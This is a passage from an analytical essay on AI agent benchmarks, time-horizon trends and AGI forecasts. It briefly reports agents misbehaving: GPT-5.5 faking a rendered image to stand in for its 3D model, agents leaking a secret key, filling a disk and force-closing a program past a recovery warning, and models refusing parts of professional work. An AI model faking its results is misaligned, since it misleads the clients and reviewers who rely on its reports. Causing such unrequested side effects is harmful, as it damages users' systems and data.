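- find the employee's details in an earlier claim;
- take account of an email that arrives while it is working;
- ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of 27 points per task. Suppose a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent gets everything right except one account code. It earns 26/27, or 96%, in partial credit but has not completed the task. An agent that made one such mistake in every such task would score 96% on partial credit and 0% on full completion.

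Partial credit better measures progress and how useful a draft would be to someone who has to finish it. Full completion is closer to what claim 3 requires, since an accounts department would send back an expense claim with the wrong code. Accordingly, Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts only full completion.

| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab |
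| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the offline subset |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, which helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The last three results come from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard, which marks them as self-reported. Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, so the right comparison is with the partial-credit score of 54.8%, though even that is loose because Astra attempted only part of the test. Comparing it with the 20.6% full-completion score at launch would wrongly suggest that agents had become more than three times as good. Astra's full-completion score can't be worked out from its partial credit, because the two measures don't rise by the same amount. Fable 5.1 scored only five points above Simular's agent on partial credit but 13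 points above it on full completion.

Speed and cost have improved too. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. In XLANG Lab's runs, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per finished task. Simular reports $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per finished task. Both per-finished-task figures assume that checking which attempts succeeded costs nothing.

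### What goes wrong in long tasks

On the tasks Opus 4.8 failed to finish, it earned about 43% of the available credit, so it typically fell well short. XLANG Lab found that agents could usually click, type and write code well enough, but they ignored requirements in the instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

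The models also succeeded less often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes.

Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. In one of these tasks, an advertisement drifted across a travel site. An agent could see the button that closed the advertisement, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

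A model that watched the screen continuously might do better at this, which somewhat supports the weaker version of claim 2. But only six of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing. Another 45 need precise work with layout or geometry, which a model might learn from still images. The agents scored lowest on tasks that required them to recover or keep track of information nobody had stated outright, a skill that video does not obviously teach.

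### Professionals' tasks and freelance projects

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 and seemed to give opposite answers.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other developers on tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other experts compared a model's output with a professional's without knowing which was which. They judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the professional's just under half the time, so the researchers concluded that the best models were approaching experts in quality.

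The best agent completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each project is a job that a freelancer had already done, mostly for paying clients, and includes the original brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators judge each result, which counts as a success if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's work.

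Part of the difference comes from the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks require a single well-specified document. The Remote Labor Index includes animation, architecture, product design, audio and games, and a client may want several files that must be consistent with one another. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent submitted an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. The agents could use Veo 3, which produces 8-second clips.

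The early successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts. A score on this index therefore understates how well an agent would do at work that is mostly text. Video also matters more in this index than it would in bookkeeping, because some clients are paying for a video.

By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. (An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, covered only 218 of the 240 projects.)

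This is rapid progress, but the test conditions also became more favourable to the models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives the original budget as $30 per project. The new runs allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. They also added a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until the first had fixed it. Nobody has reported how the older models would do with the same help.

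The new results also show why human judges are still necessary. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake the picture that was supposed to come from it. An automated judge might miss this if it didn't open the 3D file. The automated judge used by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

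Unlike in OSWorld 2.0, projects that took people longer weren't harder for the models. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. This is a problem for forecasts that extrapolate the length of task a model can complete.

Results on two newer tests differ just as widely. Agents' Last Exam covers professional work in 55 fields. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top pass rate, 45.9%, with a partial score of 77.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 has a pass rate of 43.4%. On GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, Opus 5.5 came first with only 12%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.

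GDPx puts agents in realistic workplaces for up to eight hours. Only one model scored above zero on the finance tasks, where agents have to find what they need among thousands of files, and none did on the law tasks. Safety filters lowered some scores because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused parts of the cybersecurity and biology work. Even so, a forecaster could cite either 43% or 12% for the same model as the share of professional tasks that AI can do.

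There is little public evidence of how models perform on GDPval v2, the successor to GDPval. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the test. OpenAI runs the test internally, and the article doesn't give either model's score.

### Customers, phone calls and meetings

Much of claim 3 concerns communication, which the main tests largely leave out. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to a client, such as customer service and tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. GDPval scores are based on finished work, so a model can do well without dealing with a difficult customer.

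τ-bench, a customer service test from 2024, uses one language model to play a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The AI agent being tested has a rulebook and access to the company's records, and it passes if it changes the records correctly. GPT-4o succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks. When it attempted each retail task eight times, it succeeded all eight times on fewer than a quarter of them.

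The follow-up, τ²-bench, added a phone company whose customers have to change settings on their own phones while the agent guides them. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on this part of the test. Current models can therefore probably handle routine written customer service when the rules are clear and the customer cooperates. But real customers are sometimes angry or mistaken, and some try to get refunds they aren't entitled to.

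A telephone agent also has to respond quickly. A model can reason for a minute before answering in writing, but a caller will start talking again after a few seconds. OSWorld 2.0's drifting advertisement caused a similar difficulty, because the situation changed while the model was working out what to do. Speech models that listen and talk at the same time avoid some of the delay, but they have less time to check a rulebook. Telephone agents also have to cope with accents, bad lines and interruptions.

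In a meeting, an agent has to notice when a passing remark changes the plan. The closest evidence again comes from OSWorld 2.0, where ten tasks change while the agent is working. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned only about 45% of the credit on these tasks. In the purchasing task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase.

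Agents also have to recognize when to ask the user a question. In an application for a visa document, weaker agents submitted the form without the applicant's financial evidence instead of asking for it. Opus 4.7 earned 52% of the credit on the six tasks that called for a question to the user, and GPT-5.5 earned 43%. Six tasks are too few to rank the models, but neither result suggests that an agent could take a person's place in a meeting.

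AI models score higher on narrower tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall on OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. It scored 98% at managing volunteers preparing for a flood. Users wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, which makes the subjects realistic. But making a good plan is only part of managing volunteers, which also involves dealing with those who don't turn up.

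### Patel's case for a delay

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that computer use would take longer than AI developers expected. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, had told him that reliable computer agents would exist by the end of 2026. Such an agent could do a person's taxes by searching emails and orders, chasing missing invoices, asking about doubtful expenses and filing the return. Patel bet against them for three reasons:

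- Practice is slow. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and it has to process a lot of images along the way.
- Data are scarce. The internet supplied huge amounts of text but no comparable record of people using computers.
- Simple ideas take time. Developers needed about two years after GPT-4 to train a model to reason on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. Computer use is harder to check.

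He gave even odds that AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager by 2028.

Patel is very likely to win his bet that AI won't be able to do the tax job by the end of 2026. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 is a much smaller version of that job, and agents still got it wrong in June 2026. The best reported rate of full completion is 41.7%, on tasks that typically take under two hours, whereas the tax job would take a manager a week. But progress has been fast, and Patel's own forecast of 2028 doesn't look too early.

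The shortage of data has been less of an obstacle than Patel feared. Developers now pay companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a browser or create a financial model in Excel. Agents can also avoid much of the problem by writing code, for which there is plenty of training data. Patel had acknowledged that text alone might teach a model a good deal about how software works.

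Patel's other argument has held up better. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, and rated them 5 out of 10 at tasks such as tidying transcripts. His main complaint was that they didn't improve with use. A human editor notices what the audience likes and gets better over months, while a model loses what it learned when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

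He therefore thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if developers collected more data on office tasks. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, made similar complaints in October 2025. Willison quotes him as saying that agents lacked continual learning and couldn't use computers well, and that fixing all this would take about a decade.

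One reply is that Patel's own chores don't need human-like learning. A developer could probably get most of the benefit by training a model further on his past edits. Agents can also keep notes, but agents in OSWorld 2.0 sometimes lost details they had gathered earlier in the same task, so notes probably don't yet solve the problem over six months. Even if they did, none of the main tests would detect the improvement, because the agent starts each task afresh.

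### Agents in use

OpenAI's own researchers are among the heaviest users of agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the company's estimates of how many research tasks agents finish without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

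So people still had to step in on more than half of the tasks in both groups. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that serves models to users. The low figure for software is surprising, given how well models do on coding tests, and suggests that real software work includes much that those tests leave out.

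These are OpenAI's estimates of its own product, and its researchers are unusually skilled and well funded. The median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October. Few employers would spend that much to help an accounts clerk. OpenAI also says that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct.

Measured gains in output are harder to find. Researchers can now build experimental tools in a day that used to take several. TechRadar reports that research activity has risen by several measures, but notes that this doesn't establish faster scientific progress. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from good news about AI and freelancing. Still, the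 result illustrates how agents can change what clients ask for without simply replacing the people who do the work.

A rough calculation shows why useful gains may lag behind test scores and then arrive quickly. Suppose a task takes a person 96 minutes, the median in OSWorld 2.0, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the attempt fails, the person starts again. With an agent that succeeds 20.6% of the time, the expected human time is

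20 + 0.794 × 96 ≈ 96 minutes

so the agent saves nothing. At 41.7% the figure is 76 minutes, a saving of about a fifth, and at 90% it is about 30 minutes. The 20 minutes is a guess, and a person would often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, which makes even a weak agent more useful. But the result depends heavily on the time needed for checking. An agent whose mistakes are hard to find can cost more time than it saves.

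### From a task to a job

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test called APEX-Agents. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful. But they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI could do all the work of a profession.

The most obvious difference is in the instructions. Mazeika and colleagues used only freelance projects whose briefs and files contained enough information to complete them, because otherwise nobody could mark the results fairly. But an employee may spend much of the week finding out what a client really wants, or persuading a manager that a request makes no sense.

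A job also lasts longer than any of these tests. A bookkeeper remembers that one supplier always sends its invoice twice, and that the director hates a certain chart. A company can write down only some of this knowledge for an agent.

Reliability matters more as the number of tasks grows. An agent that handles 40 invoices a week and gets 95% of them right makes about two mistakes a week, and somebody has to check all 40 to find them. In one of the few results that measure consistency, reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. An office that needs the right figure every month would have to check the model's answers.

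Someone also has to take responsibility for side effects that the task didn't mention, which an agent can cause even when it finishes the task. In OSWorld 2.0, agents published a secret access key along with a project's code, and filled a computer's disk with downloaded audio files even though they could see it was almost full. When a document recovery warning got in the way, one agent repeatedly forced the program to close.

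A company can reduce the risk by limiting what an agent may do and requiring a person to approve payments or messages to customers. That person needs to understand the work well enough to catch mistakes, and is still responsible for any they miss. If an agent files a false tax return, the tax office will pursue the business that owed the tax.

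## Dates from extrapolated trends

Success rates on office tasks describe current AI. To estimate a date for claim 3, a forecaster needs a measure that has risen steadily for years and some idea of how high it must go. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. It expresses a model's ability as a length of task, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a week, a month or a year of work.

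### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model makes six attempts at every task, and software scores the results.

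A model's success rate tends to fall as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

- p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h.
- β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

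The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, which equals h × 4^(−1/β). For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon is about 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is taken to be exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.85. If the same curve held up to 99% reliability, the 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. The 4-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, but it shows why an employer couldn't give a model with a 16-hour horizon two days of work and leave it unchecked.

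The horizon is measured in the time people take to do a task, not the time a model spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

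### The series and its doubling times

Most of the rounded figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

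METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. It added no further models over the summer. Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves nearly everything, a few of the hardest tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, and one or two different results can move the estimate by many hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. David Rein of METR has urged people to take its warnings about noise literally.

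In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

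Estimates of the speed differ by a factor of more than two:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original METR paper, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| METR's revised tasks, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | 4 and 4.5 months | 8× and 6.3× |
| METR's revised tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

The first figure is from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which already suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before for the revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. The 89-day figure is probably a little too short, because METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

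Nathan Witkin raises a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the whole scale is suspect because the timings come from a very small and biased group of people. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, equal to about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, since an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, that could still distort the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

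The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 look less impressive. But o1 was already past the easy stretch, and only 14 months later Opus 4.6 had a horizon 18 times as long, a doubling about every three and a half months. Fithian's result therefore casts more doubt on the earlier part of the trend than on the recent growth that alarms people.

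### From 16 hours to a month of work

The next calculation is plain arithmetic and not anyone's forecast. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours at 50% success, reaching it takes

log2(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

Starting from 3.1 hours at 80% success, it takes log2(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75 doublings. Counting from April 2026:

| Doubling time | A month of work at 50% | A month of work at 80% |
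|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (February 2027) | 17 months (September 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (June 2027) | 23 months (March 2028) |
| 196 days | 22 months (February 2028) | 37 months (May 2029) |

The choice of doubling time and success rate moves the date by more than two years, apart from any disagreement about what the number means. The starting points matter less. The 16 hours is a lower bound, and if the true figure were 32, the 50% dates would arrive one doubling time earlier. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours on the 80% chart, which would make the 80% dates about six weeks earlier with a four-month doubling time.

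The calculation assumes that growth stays exponential at the same rate, that 80% horizons keep growing as fast as 50% horizons, and that a month-long task is a longer version of METR's current ones. It covers only self-contained software tasks with a clear test of success, done by somebody new to the project. That limited coverage and the assumption about month-long tasks are the main concerns for office work. A month of a bookkeeper's time is mostly a string of short jobs, and METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. AI might therefore do much of a bookkeeper's work long before its horizon reached a month, if it were reliable enough. Even with a horizon of a year, it might fail if it couldn't remember how the director likes things done.

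### Which curve to extend

METR chose an exponential because it fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a particular date. It rejects a logistic curve, which would level off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. This is a reasonable way to choose a default, but it's weak evidence against an eventual slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't show where a ceiling is until growth has begun to slow.

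Growth could also be faster. A person who can run a five-year project can usually run a ten-year one, so at some point doubling the length of a task may stop making it much harder. In the formula, β would then shrink and the horizon would grow disproportionately. In the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant argues that models' success now falls no more steeply with task length than people's does, which would make an infinite horizon plausible. But the participant admits that the trend in the slope is very noisy, and would rather extrapolate the horizon directly.

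*METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, put growth at about ten times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. A developer that raises that share from 1% to 50% gives reinforcement learning 50 times as much computation without increasing the total, but it can't do this again. METR's November results suggest that growth hadn't slowed by late 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

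### Code, screens and judgement

AI that does most office work has to do more than write software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other benchmarks, including tests of operating a computer, answering questions about videos, and driving, but warned that many of the data were less robust. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but growing at a similar rate. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but this result is hard to interpret because the answer to a question may appear in ten seconds of the video.

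If time horizons in one domain are k times shorter than in another but grow at the same rate, the first domain reaches any given horizon log2(k) doublings later. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6, so the delay is 21 to 27 months if horizons double every four months and 2.9 to 3.6 years if they double every 196 days. If the lagging domain also grows more slowly, the delay keeps increasing. METR found that the horizon of Tesla's driving software grew by only 0.6 doublings a year.

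OSWorld 2.0 provides the best later check on the computer-use gap. In summer 2026, two leading agents completed less than a quarter of its tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizon on these tasks was presumably below 45 minutes. Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, had a 12-hour horizon on METR's software tasks, at least 16 times as long. The comparison is rough because OSWorld 2.0 fails an agent for one wrong detail out of 27, but a large gap evidently remained.

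Agents can do some visual work through code alone, such as editing a spreadsheet's file without looking at the spreadsheet. Where an agent does have to look, a program can often check whether it clicked the right thing, so developers can use the same kind of reinforcement learning that worked for code. This approach seems unlikely to work for choosing a research direction or judging a philosophical argument, where models also did worse than people in METR's November tests. For office work, the lag in judgement may therefore matter more than the lag in vision.

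### Horizons in real research work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own researchers' use of agents. He estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasters often estimate a new model's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's.

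If horizons keep doubling every four months, a factor of 33 is a lag of 20 months. Part of the gap also arises because METR times people who are new to the task. Naam acknowledges that they may take up to ten times longer than an expert on the project, and removing a factor of ten leaves a gap of a factor of three or four. His stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because real-world 80% horizons rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted.

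The success rates seen earlier for OpenAI's 2–4 hour and 4–8 hour research tasks, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), make it possible to check this roughly. Putting METR's kind of curve through the middle of each range gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. If this pattern is right, agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. Forecasters who extrapolate 50% horizons and sceptics who look at 80% horizons could then both be correct about the same agents. METR expects the two horizons to keep growing at similar rates, as they have on its own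 tasks. The 80% horizon matters more to an employer who wants work done unsupervised.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds trends like these into a larger model. Its main milestone used to be the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model gets to a date roughly as follows:

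1. The forecasters project how much computing power and how many researchers AI companies will have.
2. Researchers and experiments produce better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation.
3. Training computation multiplied by this gain in efficiency gives the "effective compute".
4. The forecasters judge how much effective compute an automated coder would need, originally from METR's horizons.
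5. As AI takes over more of the coding, and later the choice of experiments, step 2 speeds up.

They don't know most of these quantities, so they run the model many times with different plausible values and take the median date.

Step 4 requires a large judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, so plain exponential growth from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours would reach it after 9.3 doublings, in about May 2029. Kokotajlo's median was earlier, in mid-2028, because he also allowed for horizons that grow faster than exponentially and for AI that speeds up research.

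The group has since become less attached to this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, by estimating how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles. With invented numbers, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, (uplift − 1) is 0.5. If an automated coder would make them 9 times as fast, (uplift − 1) has to reach 8, which takes four doublings, or two years at six months each. This threshold is easier to define, but measuring how much AI speeds people up is notoriously hard.

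The group's published medians have moved a lot within a year:

| Published | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 (headline); late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Before 2029 (Kokotajlo); about 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all authors) |

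A superhuman AI researcher is one good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Such a system would also have to do the coding, so the November forecast implies an automated coder by the same date at the latest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Of these forecasts, this one comes closest to claim 3. It rests on the expectation that automated researchers would quickly develop whatever abilities office work still requires, including better vision if it turns out to matter. It is not based on a trend in office work.

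The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Power, chips and better algorithms

Effective compute shows why forecasters disagree about physical limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training computation grows by a factor of 4 each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12. Suppose also that horizons double every four months at this pace. The table shows how other growth rates would change the doubling time.

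| Case | Computation | Algorithms | Effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4× | 3× | 12× | 4.0 months |
| Power or chips run short | 2× | 3× | 6× | 5.5 months |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 4× | 9× | 36× | 2.8 months |
| Both | 2× | 9× | 18× | 3.4 months |

(Doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, and 3 × 3 = 9.)

A shortage that halves the yearly growth factor of computation delays AGI but doesn't prevent it, and AI's help with research can more than offset the delay. The last row is too optimistic, though, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on the same scarce chips, so a shortage would also slow algorithmic progress.

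The December 2025 version of the AI Futures model accounted for these limits. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a commentary in the Japanese trade press, attributes the model's later dates to power shortages, delays in building data centres and a limited supply of chips, which the earlier model had treated in much less detail. The group still accepts these constraints but now forecasts 2027, because it thinks AI is speeding up research enough to reach AGI before they slow progress.

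### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Most of the evidence for this comes from one report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published their findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused this. Allowing for other uncertainties, it thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI developing its own successors.)

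Lifland and colleagues call this report the biggest single influence on their new dates, so its weaknesses also weaken those dates. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including the evidence METR found most convincing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra also wants far more concrete evidence. The scores depend on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that from public models alone, you could argue for a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, though he thinks the internal models rule this out. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster-growing spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

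A doubling of the pace is also much less than Anthropic's staff report about themselves. Those who use its best internal model say that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People may be bad at judging this, or some of the work may not speed up at all. If half of a research project were waiting for experiments to run, and AI made the other half 12 times as fast, the project would go

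1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.85 times as fast,

and even infinitely fast AI could only double its speed. METR says that it saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress. This is important if true, since the forecast for 2027 needs the speed-up to keep growing. Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well.

METR's own experiments gave less dramatic results. It asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task from a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that four of the six models achieved little or nothing with budgets of up to $10,000, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People were better value once the budget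 passed some point no higher than $3,300. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and newer models may do better. But frontier research also consists largely of improving things that skilled people have already worked on.

Even if AI does speed up research, the effect may fade because ideas get harder to find. If every doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, AI has to keep doubling the speed of research just to hold progress steady. Progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI adds more research than the next improvement requires. Nobody has measured this well enough to say whether this is happening.

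### The pauses of 2026

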